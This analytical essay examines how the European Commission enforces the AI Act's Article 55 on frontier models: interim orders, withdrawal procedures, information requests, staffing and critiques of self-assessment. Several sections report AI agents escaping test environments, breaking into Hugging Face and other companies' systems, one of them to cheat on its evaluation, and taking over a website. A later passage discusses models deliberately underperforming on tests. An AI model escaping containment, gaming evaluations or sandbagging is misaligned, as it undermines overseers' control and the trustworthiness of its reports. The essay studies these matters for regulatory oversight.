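A company could also challenge the clause's validity. The Commission adopted the regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which allow it to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. Neither article mentions an emergency ban. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* described the draft as a procedural text that "does not create new substantive obligations", but keeping a product off the market is hard to call procedural. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict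 a model, and that the regulation only determines how soon it may act.

It is also unclear what a company would risk by disobeying an interim order. Article 101 provides fines for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93, but an interim order comes from a different legal text, so the Commission might have to fine the company for the underlying infringement instead.

Even a doubtful power to stop a release has some deterrent effect, since few companies would want to launch a model while openly defying the Commission. But the Commission would have to learn of the danger in time, and under the Code it might not receive the Model Report until the day of release.

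### From a first doubt to a withdrawal

Suppose a model has been on sale in the EU for 60 days when the scientific panel learns that people with little training are using it to break into hospital networks. The Act sets almost no deadlines for what happens next, so the intervals here are invented.

1. **Day 0.** The panel sends the AI Office an alert. The Commission informs the European AI Board, on which the member states sit, and gives the provider 30 days to hand over its cyber test results.
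2. **Day 30.** The provider replies that it judged the risk acceptable under its own criteria. The AI Office considers the evidence insufficient, consults the Board and requests access to the model within 20 days.
3. **Day 50.** Independent experts start testing. They need 60 days.
4. **Day 110.** The experts report that a simple trick defeats the safeguards. In a structured dialogue with the AI Office, the provider offers to check the identity of its users. If the Commission accepted, it could make that promise binding and close the case, with the model still on sale.
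5. **Day 140.** The Commission decides that identity checks are not enough and requests a withdrawal.

Article 94 gives the provider the procedural rights that businesses have under the EU's general market surveillance rules, including a hearing before the last step unless the matter is too urgent.

If the provider refuses to withdraw the model, the Commission can start proceedings to fine it. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings, and the provider then has at least 21 days to answer, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The provider can see the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, except the Commission's internal papers, under confidentiality terms. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and each step in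 its investigation restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years. Time spent in court does not count toward these limits.

The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The provider could presumably also challenge the withdrawal request and ask the judges to suspend it during the case. If they agreed, the model would stay on the market until the case ended.

An interim order could be much faster, but it might not be available here, because it requires evidence of an infringement and the panel's alert is evidence of danger. A provider that tested carefully but missed the trick may not have broken Article 55. The Commission would then have to take the slower route, even though the danger to hospitals would be the same.

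### What happens when nobody acts

When the Commission requests withdrawal, the model has been on the EU market for 200 days. If the company had needed approval first, the same 140 days of questions and testing would have come before launch.

The two arrangements differ even more when the evidence is unclear, because uncertainty counts against whoever has the burden of proof. Suppose the experts had reported on day 110 that they could not tell how much the model helped attackers. The Commission would have no "serious and substantiated concern" to rely on, so the model would stay on sale. Under an approval rule, a company with the same report would have failed to make its case, and the model would stay off the market.

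Article 55 does put part of the burden on the provider. A provider with weak documentation may have to answer awkward questions and may eventually be fined. But it can keep selling the model, at least at first, while the Commission investigates.

An authority that has to intervene also needs to notice the problem, find staff to examine it and accept the consequences. After 200 days, hospitals and businesses may have built software on the model, and withdrawing the model would break that software. Intervening may also provoke political retaliation. The Next Web reported that Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law. Refusing to approve a model could draw the same threat, but it would not take away a product that people already relied on.

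Prior approval would delay a model's benefits. The model in this example might also help hospitals find and repair weaknesses in their networks, and they would wait 140 days for it. When companies replace their best models every few months, such a delay could use up much of a model's commercial life. Reviewing models after release lets the Commission concentrate on the few that worry it and learn from how people use them. This approach is reasonable for harms that build up slowly and that a withdrawal can stop, but it is poorly suited to a harm that is severe, sudden or permanent.

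### Models that nobody can take back

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. Withdrawing a system stops its further supply, while recalling it means returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. Both are technically simple for a model that runs only on its developer's servers.

Even then, the Commission's power covers only the EU market. A company could withdraw a model there and keep selling it in the United States or Asia, where someone could still use it to attack a European hospital. Requiring approval before release would have the same weakness if the company launched the model only outside the EU.

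Published parameters are a harder problem because anyone who downloads them has a complete copy of the model. With suitable hardware, that person can run the model offline, retrain it to remove its safeguards and share it. The copy does not need to contact the developer, so the developer cannot disable it or force an update. Theft of the parameters would have much the same result.

The Commission could ask the provider to take down its download page, and large hosting sites might remove their copies. That would slow the model's spread and keep some businesses from adopting it, but copies on private machines would remain. Most owners of those machines are not providers, so the Commission cannot send them a request under Article 93. A larger fine would not help, because the provider cannot retrieve those copies.

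A veto on a model of this kind has to come before publication to be effective. The Commission's only power that might work that early is the interim order. To use it in time, the Commission would need advance warning of the release and evidence of an infringement.

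## How have the Commission's powers been used so far?

By 6 December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers began, the Commission had used only the mildest of them, the power to request information. It had not announced any model evaluations, formal proceedings, restrictions or fines under the rules for general-purpose models.

The Commission is reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Both cases concern incidents that the companies disclosed in July, in which their models broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests.

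### Dialogue before formal powers

Since August 2025, before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with the providers of the most advanced models to improve how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. It says that "nothing changes in August" in that respect.

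Providers seem to have found this comfortable. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose AI providers, describes the supervision before August as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Dialogue helps a small regulator because an engineer can clear up in an hour what might take weeks of letters. But the Commission has said little in public about what any company changed as a result, so outsiders can't tell whether the dialogue was productive.

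When the powers began, the AI Office also opened new channels for information from outside the companies' compliance departments. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers, and a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. The whistleblower tool is probably the most useful for Article 55, because the company that made a model holds most of the evidence about its risks. The 60-member scientific panel had recently held its first meeting, and the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, partly to support testing.

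### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating an agent powered by two of its models in a test environment that should have kept it off the internet. An agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and then, to cheat on its evaluation, broke into the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. Hugging Face is an American platform where developers store and share AI models and code.

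Anthropic similarly disclosed on 30 July that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests that should have kept them away from real targets.

Accounts differ on how the EU found out about the incidents. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). But Commission officials told Reuters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission privately before the incidents became public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

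The officials were better placed than Benifei to know what the Commission had received. He may still have been right about the Parliament, if the Commission did not pass the news on. The officials also did not say how far in advance the companies had called, so the warning could have come as little as an hour before the blog post.

The Code sets deadlines for this. A signatory must send the AI Office a first report within a fixed time after learning that its model was involved in a serious incident:

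- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

It must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, so the five-day limit is the natural one to apply in both cases. Without the dates on which each company understood what its models had done, the officials' statement is not enough to show whether either company met that limit.

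Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. For example, a company might not have to report an escape that it stopped before any damage occurred, although the AI Office would surely want to know about it.

In July the Commission could not yet fine anyone for failing to report. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology companies, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence" and described Europe's response as "silence" in comments for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The article appeared a day before the officials spoke to Reuters, so the criticism holds for the Commission's public response, but it is much harder to judge whether it applies to what the Commission was doing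 in private.

### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, under the title "Simple request for information", on 24 August (Mätzler), three weeks after its powers began. Some other accounts give 29 August, but that cannot be right, because a spokesman had confirmed the requests by 26 August, when Borak (2026) reported them in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, published that weekend.

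The Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia but did not name them. It left out some providers because it had already been in close contact with them, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Nemko Digital of an interview Virkkunen gave to the news site Euractiv. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received a request, and none had replied when it published.

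The safety questions covered:

- protection of the model and its physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by other AI systems;
- the access that the company gives external evaluators;
- what the company does with those evaluators' safety recommendations;
- how it monitors use of the model after release.

Reports disagree about which companies had to answer the safety questions. Nemko Digital describes a separate set of copyright questions sent to the 30 or more companies, while Borak describes requests that covered safety, security and training together. Mätzler's account is the easiest to reconcile with both, because he writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. That article covers few providers, so most recipients probably did not receive those questions.

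The questions are better than a request for policy documents would have been, because a company can write a good procedure for working with external evaluators but would find it more awkward to explain why it ignored their recommendations. However, none of the reported questions requires a company to defend its acceptance criteria, the part of the process in which it has the most freedom.

An information request also doesn't imply that the Commission suspects anyone. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) calls the requests a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. In May, Christoph had contrasted two ways for the AI Office to begin. It could question all signatories of the Code as a matter of routine, or wait for a specific failure and look reactive. The August requests come close to the routine approach, but they followed a summer of incidents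 that Commission staff almost certainly had in mind when drafting them.

### From incident reports to possible proceedings

Another incident followed within weeks. In early September the Commission confirmed that it had received a report about OpenAI agents that had taken over a German website. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said, "We have seen many losses of control recently" (The Star, *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site*, 2026). This is modest evidence that the reporting duty works, at least for an incident that would have attracted attention anyway.

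In October Virkkunen named recipients for the first time. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported an interview in which she said the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. Asked about company leaders who warn that AI might destroy humanity, she replied that such warnings could be marketing, but that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Signatories already promise roughly this in Measure 4.2.

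Two days later, Euronews reported that the requests to the two American companies concerned the July disclosures. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which follows the Euronews account, adds that the companies had first volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. It is unclear whether the requests were the August questionnaires or a further round. Stanciuc dates them to October, but the topics Virkkunen listed in a Dublin speech (security, external evaluation and monitoring of use) closely match the August questions.

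The Commission had asked more questions by late November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a report by the news site Rapporteur that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Four months after the Hugging Face break-in, it was still trying to establish the number of incidents. Either the companies' reports had not given it a full count or it did not want to rely on them.

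A formal proceeding would have to deal with the Act's exemption for research. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. In October, lawyers doubted that the Act reaches that far, because both incidents happened during testing (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

Whether the duties applied may depend on which models were involved. Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship. If it was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI could hardly argue that further tests of it were pre-market research. For an unreleased model, the Commission would have to rely on its own reading of when the duties begin. A case on that point would be useful even without a fine, because it could bring the question before the Court of Justice.

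### Access to Mythos

The EU's attempt to get access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with dangerous cyberattack capabilities, showed in spring 2026 how little the Commission could demand before August. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the EU was pressing Anthropic for access while OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model of its own. In a report carried by the American radio station KFGO, Regnier said talks with Anthropic were "not at a stage where we can speculate on potential access or not".

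Even OpenAI's offer left open who would use it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the candidates were the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, the AI Office, and the Commission department that the office belongs to.

Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. ENISA advises the Commission on cybersecurity but does not enforce Article 55. No public report shows that the AI Office had access to the model, before or after August.

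The talks with OpenAI were at least partly about cyber defence, since the company presented its offer as a way to give European institutions and businesses tools to protect their networks. A model suitable for that purpose could come with too many restrictions to be useful for checking whether a provider has assessed its own model properly.

Virkkunen told the Parliament that from August "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory". The Commission has since used its power to request information, but has not announced any use of its power to access models. It therefore has no public test results of its own to compare with a company's account of its model.

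### How many people do the work

Several staffing figures are in circulation, and they count different things.

| Figure | When reported | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 140 | Before August 2026 | The whole AI Office | Virkkunen, in Pisonero Hernández |
| More than 40 | Before August 2026 | The AI safety unit | Virkkunen, in Pisonero Hernández |
| 36 | 28 July 2026 | The unit that evaluates models | Stan |
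| 145 | 30 July 2026 | The whole AI Office, in six teams | A Commission official, in Soares |
| 38 | 30 July 2026 | The AI safety team | A Commission official, in Soares |
| 34 | 30 July 2026 | The regulation and compliance team | A Commission official, in Soares |
| 38 more | 30 July 2026 | Proposed posts that depend on the 2027 EU budget | Soares |

The 36 and the first 38 probably describe the same unit, counted at slightly different times or in slightly different ways. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, presented the 38 additional people as a team that the EU was rolling out that day, but Soares reports that the Commission had only proposed the posts, which still had to go through the budget procedure. Soares's account is more specific and explains where the number comes from, so the AI Office most likely began enforcement without the additional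 staff.

Dividing the 38 people in the safety team by the 5 to 15 providers that Article 55 was expected to cover gives a rough idea of its capacity:

38 ÷ 15 ≈ 2.5 people per provider

38 ÷ 5 = 7.6 people per provider

That should be enough to read the documents and ask good questions, especially since most of the unit has a technical background. It looks small for evaluating several frontier models independently, although the office can hire outside experts.

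The 38 proposed posts would help, but even if they all went to the safety team, it would have 76 people, fewer than the 100 that the drafters of the Code's safety chapter had urged. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The new staff would also spend some of their time on the office's new responsibility for AI systems.

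### Calls to act early

Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society organisations wrote to Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, asking them to use the new tools "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the regime's credibility depends on the Commission imposing penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She said only about 35 people were working on enforcement. She wanted them to focus on the few companies with the most capable models, without waiting for a major incident.

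The Commission has followed part of this advice. It asked questions early, with additional questions for the providers of the most capable models. But it put its most pointed questions to two companies that had already had a public accident, although Touzet had warned against neglecting risks that had not yet produced visible warnings, such as biological weapons.

Uuk summarises a second letter, sent in the autumn to the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet. In it, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, together with two members of the Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, asked for the Commission to follow its information requests with the stronger powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies say about things like training compute and test results. The second request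 seems more urgent, because a company's answers are much more useful to a regulator that can check them.

Von der Leyen went further than either letter in her State of the Union address on 16 September. She called for pacing the development of frontier models because of their disruptive potential and promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries (Euronews, *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). Members of the Parliament had mixed reactions, and sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are based outside the EU (Euronews, *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU*, 2026).

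The speech gave the Commission no new powers. Article 55 has no mechanism for setting the pace of development across an industry, and the Commission could at most slow one provider at a time. By November the EU was pursuing international rules instead. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Virkkunen was raising the matter through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and that von der Leyen hoped to discuss it with the new US Congress.

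### The first year of the Digital Services Act

The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. These duties began to apply in August 2023. That December, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, and cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. Christoph notes that none of these cases led to a fine within the first year, but he argues that platforms took the law more seriously once the Commission started asking questions and publishing preliminary findings.

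The Commission also continued to send information requests alongside its investigations. On one day in March 2024, it opened the case against AliExpress and questioned eight platforms about the risks that AI, including deepfakes, posed to elections, according to the Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder.

The Commission took just under four months to open its first case under the Digital Services Act. If the AI Office opens a case against OpenAI or Anthropic in December or January, it will have taken only slightly longer, four or five months from when its powers began in August 2026. But providers had already been subject to Article 55 for a year when those powers began, so the AI Office is much slower if the time is counted from the start of the duties. It could have used that year to work out which companies to investigate first.

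It also has a harder job. Christoph points out that the earlier team had more staff and years of experience with competition cases. Its investigators could also find much illegal content or a deceptive design by opening the app, whereas checking whether a company tested its model properly requires the company's files or access to the model.

So the lack of a fine after four months is weak evidence that the Commission is unwilling to impose one. The requests show that it will put formal questions to large American companies, even after Donald Trump's threats over the Google fine, but not whether it would order a company to change a model, let alone withdraw one. It is also too early to credit the Commission with making any model safer, because OpenAI and Anthropic had strong reasons of their own to improve their security after the break-ins.

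The pace of investigation that was tolerable for social media may be too slow for AI. A platform is usually much the same after a two-year investigation, but in that time an AI company could have replaced, several times over, the model that prompted the investigation.

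## Is Article 55 only documented self-assessment?

Critics describe Article 55 as self-assessment with paperwork, in which a company examines its own model, approves it and files its reasons. Their argument has five premises:

1. The provider chooses the tests. Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, points out that the adversarial testing does not have to be external.
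2. The provider sets the limit. CSET notes that providers determine for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and Wachter considers the lack of "normative thresholds" the main weakness of the approach.
3. The provider judges the result. Wachter calls this kind of arrangement self-certification.
4. The provider gains from the release. CSET finds it easy to see how commercial interests could get in the way of caution.
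5. The provider shows its reasoning only at the point of release, and even then mostly in private. Clarke (2026), in *An Evaluation of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act against a Normative Framework*, describes the duties as mostly internal matters "subject to only limited external disclosure".

Clarke, an information technology consultant and researcher, assessed other parts of the Act against 16 criteria but decided that the rules for general-purpose models were not meaningful enough to assess in this way. He finished his draft in May 2026, before the Commission's enforcement powers began, and his discussion of Article 55 mentions codes of practice only in passing.

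Wachter also wrote before the Code existed. She first criticised self-certification for high-risk AI systems, most of whose providers assess their own conformity with standards that industry helps to write, and then extended the criticism to general-purpose models. It does not fit those models exactly, because Article 55 requires no conformity assessment and in that respect requires less than her criticism implies.

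### Who tests the model

The Code limits the provider's choice of tests. It requires each evaluation to be accurate in the test setting, to be a fair guide to how the model behaves elsewhere, and to be reproducible (Samwald et al.). The methods must be at least state of the art, and the provider must be able to justify its choice if the AI Office asks. A provider could not comply by running one easy benchmark, but it could still choose, from several respectable tests, the one on which its model looks least dangerous.

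Appendix 3.5 of the Code therefore adds independent external evaluators, who test the model alongside the company's own staff. They must know the risk in question, have experience of testing models and keep information secure. The company must give them adequate time and access, including, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It may not store or analyse their test inputs or the model's answers without their permission.

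An evaluator counts as independent if it has no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company and is free from its control. The Code does not specify when being paid by a company amounts to financial dependence. One paid contract probably doesn't, but a small testing firm that earned most of its income from a single developer would be hard to call independent.

The company also selects the evaluator. In the Model Report it must explain that choice, attach any available report from the evaluator as far as confidentiality allows, and describe whether and how the findings influenced its decision to release the model. An evaluator who considers the model too dangerous cannot stop the release, but a company that went ahead would be acting against written advice that the AI Office could probably read.

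There are two exemptions. A company needs no external evaluator for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. It can also go ahead without one if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. In that case it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it judges the risk. In the invented case of the model that succeeded on 52% of cyberattack tasks, the provider might raise its safety margin from 10 points to 15:

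52 + 15 = 67

With a limit of 70%, the model still passes. The exemption is practical because few organisations can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and a shortage of testers should not block every release. But the company decides how much to allow for the lack of an outside assessment.

Outside testers have a stronger position after release. The company must give an adequate number of them free access to the model's most capable version, including its written reasoning where that exists. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. A company that missed something serious therefore risks a public correction within a couple of months, which gives it a reason to test honestly before release.

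Wachter would prefer something like the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to undergo external audits and give vetted researchers access to their data. The Code comes much closer to this than Article 55 does. But a platform's auditor reports on whether the company complies with the law, while an evaluator under the Code's Appendix 3.5 tests the model and does not have to examine the decision to release it.

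### Who sets the limit

*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act lets companies define systemic risk through their own assessments and their part in drafting the Code. Carey expects them to favour risks that engineers can measure, and cites as evidence a draft of the Code that moved fundamental rights to a list of risks for "potential consideration".

The final Code addresses some of these concerns. Independent experts drafted it, companies were among the many parties consulted, and no signatory can leave out the four compulsory risks. But fundamental rights did not become a separate compulsory category, so Carey was partly right about the direction.

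His objection is much stronger on the question of how much of each risk is acceptable, which the Code lets the company decide. The usual reply is that the company must set its criteria before it sees the results. That reply is weaker the more the criteria change, and companies have often revised theirs.

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. Some revisions have made the policies stricter. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and the company's internal use of its models. It also credits Meta with describing more fully how the company identifies risks.

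Other revisions have loosened the rules:

- In April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.
- In May 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards had to withstand. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4 under that standard.
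- In 2026, version 3.0 of the same policy retreated from Anthropic's commitment to pause.

The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios concluded in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

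In May 2025, before the Code existed, Anthropic made the kind of late change that advance criteria should prevent. Today Anthropic would have to record the change and explain it to the AI Office, but it could still make the change.

A company could reasonably argue that its competitors' models matter, because one more model adds less danger if attackers can already get the same help from a rival's. But the Code's test is whether the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, so a company making this argument ought to show how little its own model adds. A second similar model can also increase the danger, for instance if it is cheaper or has weaker safeguards.

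Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the Code, so Measure 4.2 still commits them not to release a model whose risks they judge unacceptable, despite the retreat from pause pledges. They can, however, rewrite the criteria for that judgement.

### A judge with a stake in the verdict

A company that finds its own model too dangerous gives up revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors. CSET cited a review in which fewer than half of the firms examined reported substantive testing for large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. Commercial pressure is a plausible reason, but a lack of expertise could also explain it.

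The Code tries to limit the conflict of interest by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not run research or products. The Future of Life Institute found that authority over releases was often weaker than under the Code's arrangement. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. It was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives, and xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to the decision to release.

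Companies sometimes hold models back. In spring 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. A successor with safeguards, Fable 5, reached the public only in June. This is good evidence that developers don't always find their own models acceptable. It is less clear what Anthropic would have done if a rival had already been selling the same abilities.

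OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 looks similar but is weaker evidence of self-restraint. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that the US government had asked for the limit so that it could assess the model's capabilities.

In November 2026 OpenAI described stricter internal checks in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough. Earlier that autumn it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days after a research model gained limited internet access. The review before staff use comes earlier than anything Article 55 clearly requires, but OpenAI designed these checks and can change them.

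The conflict of interest can also affect the reports that companies write about their own models. The AI Office relies on these reports, but it can't easily tell from a well-written one whether the writers felt free to reach an unwelcome conclusion.

### What the AI Office sees, and when

Wachter objected that providers need not submit their risk evaluations and that the authorities would learn of a problem only after harm occurred. That was a fair reading of Article 55 alone. But under the Code, the AI Office receives the Framework before a release and normally the Model Report by the day of release, so the complaint about secrecy now applies mainly to what the public can see.

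The Model Report must include at least five random samples from each relevant test, which makes selective reporting harder. Five is a small number, though. Suppose that a model deliberately underperforms in 2% of many thousands of test runs. The chance that five random samples contain at least one of those runs is:

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%

With 100 samples, it is:

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

The AI Office can ask for more samples. The company must also send any individual run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, but it has to notice that run first. The samples are therefore most useful if the office routinely asks for many and has people to read them.

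The threat of a fine for false information should discourage a company from inventing a test score. It does much less to prevent poor judgement, because a company that sincerely overrates its safeguards is not lying.

Employees may know when an accurate report leaves out something important, and they can tell the AI Office through its whistleblower tool. The Code offers them only modest support. It lists non-retaliation, alongside anonymous staff surveys, as one possible sign of a healthy risk culture and not as a separate duty, though EU whistleblower law applies independently of the Code. A whistleblowing policy may also fail in practice. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta's policy reasonable marks but found that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

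Timing is harder to fix. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were communicating and collaborating before the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside the company's supposedly secure environment. A Model Report that arrives on the day of release is too late to address a danger that arises before release. The AI Office would have the company's general Framework and, afterwards, an incident report. It would normally have no argument that the particular model was safe to run internally, unless the internal use itself counted as placing the model on the market.

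### How outsiders rate the companies

Two organisations have scored how developers manage risk. In 2025, SaferAI rated companies on how they identify and reduce risks, and put none above "weak". The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a company survey, with a cutoff of 3 June 2026. It averaged their grades on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3. The table covers six of the nine.

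| Company | Signed the Code's safety chapter | SaferAI score, 2025 | Index score and grade, 2026 | Index grade for safety framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 35% | 2.66 (C+) | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | 2.28 (C) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | 20% | 2.01 (C) | C |
| Meta | No | 22% | 1.32 (D+) | C- |
| xAI | Yes | 18% | 0.65 (F) | D |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Not available | 0.33 (F) | F |

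Meta, which did not sign the Code, scored higher in the 2026 index than two companies that did. A signature was evidently a poor guide to a company's practice, at least before enforcement began. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), compared practice with the Code more directly and found that companies fell short on basics such as independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for safeguards.

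SaferAI's scores for Anthropic and Google DeepMind had fallen since October 2024. Its founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies. Both ratings therefore reward a company for making written commitments, which are relevant to Article 55 but do not show that its models are safe. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also notes that the index's scores do not certify how safely individual models perform.

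The index also measures things that have little to do with a release decision, including military work and support for a public statement on superintelligence. One of its reviewers, Stuart Russell, later joined the autumn appeal for the Commission to use its stronger powers. Mistral's F may partly reflect missing information, since the company did not answer the survey and the reviewers could not have seen any unpublished Framework it had sent to the AI Office. I would not put much weight on the difference between a C and a C+. The repeated finding that thresholds are vague and independent checks are scarce is more convincing because it matches the companies' own documents.

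### Regulation through the company's own plans

Letting companies plan their own safety measures is an established way to regulate. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer distinguish between rules that prescribe equipment or methods, rules that set a result firms must achieve, and rules that require firms to study their own risks and write plans to control them. American food-safety rules require such plans. A seafood plant identifies the steps at which food could become unsafe, sets a limit for each (such as a minimum cooking temperature), monitors it, and keeps records for inspectors.

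Coglianese and Lazer consider this approach most useful when firms differ greatly and the government cannot easily measure the result. Article 55 fits the second condition well, because nobody can readily observe how much a model has raised the risk of a rare catastrophe. It fits the first less well, because it covers few providers and their models resemble one another more than food plants do. Common limits might therefore work if regulators knew where to set them.

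Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a tougher version, enforced self-regulation, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The company still writes the rules, but a public agency has to approve them. The table compares enforced self-regulation with Article 55 for a company that follows the Code.

| Question | Enforced self-regulation | Article 55 with the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the company's rules? | The company | The company |
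| Who approves them? | A public agency, which can send them back | The company |
| Who monitors compliance? | A unit inside the company, with agency oversight | An executive and an internal auditor, with AI Office oversight |
| What if management overrules the monitors? | The company's compliance director must tell the agency | No separate report, though the Model Report must describe how the company decided |
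| What can the authorities punish? | A breach of the approved rules | A breach of Article 55, which the Commission must establish |

The lack of approval matters most, because an agency that had approved a limit of 60% could hold the company to it, whereas the AI Office first has to argue that a limit of 70% was inadequate. But approval would also make the agency partly responsible for a bad limit, and companies might write cautious, uninformative rules to get them approved.

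Some evidence suggests that planning duties can work without a fixed limit. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear studied laws in 14 American states that required factories to plan how to reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals. Massachusetts, for instance, made factories write a plan but did not make them carry it out. Using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, Bennear compared changes in the states with such laws to changes elsewhere. The laws reduced toxic releases by about 30%, but the effect faded after roughly six years.

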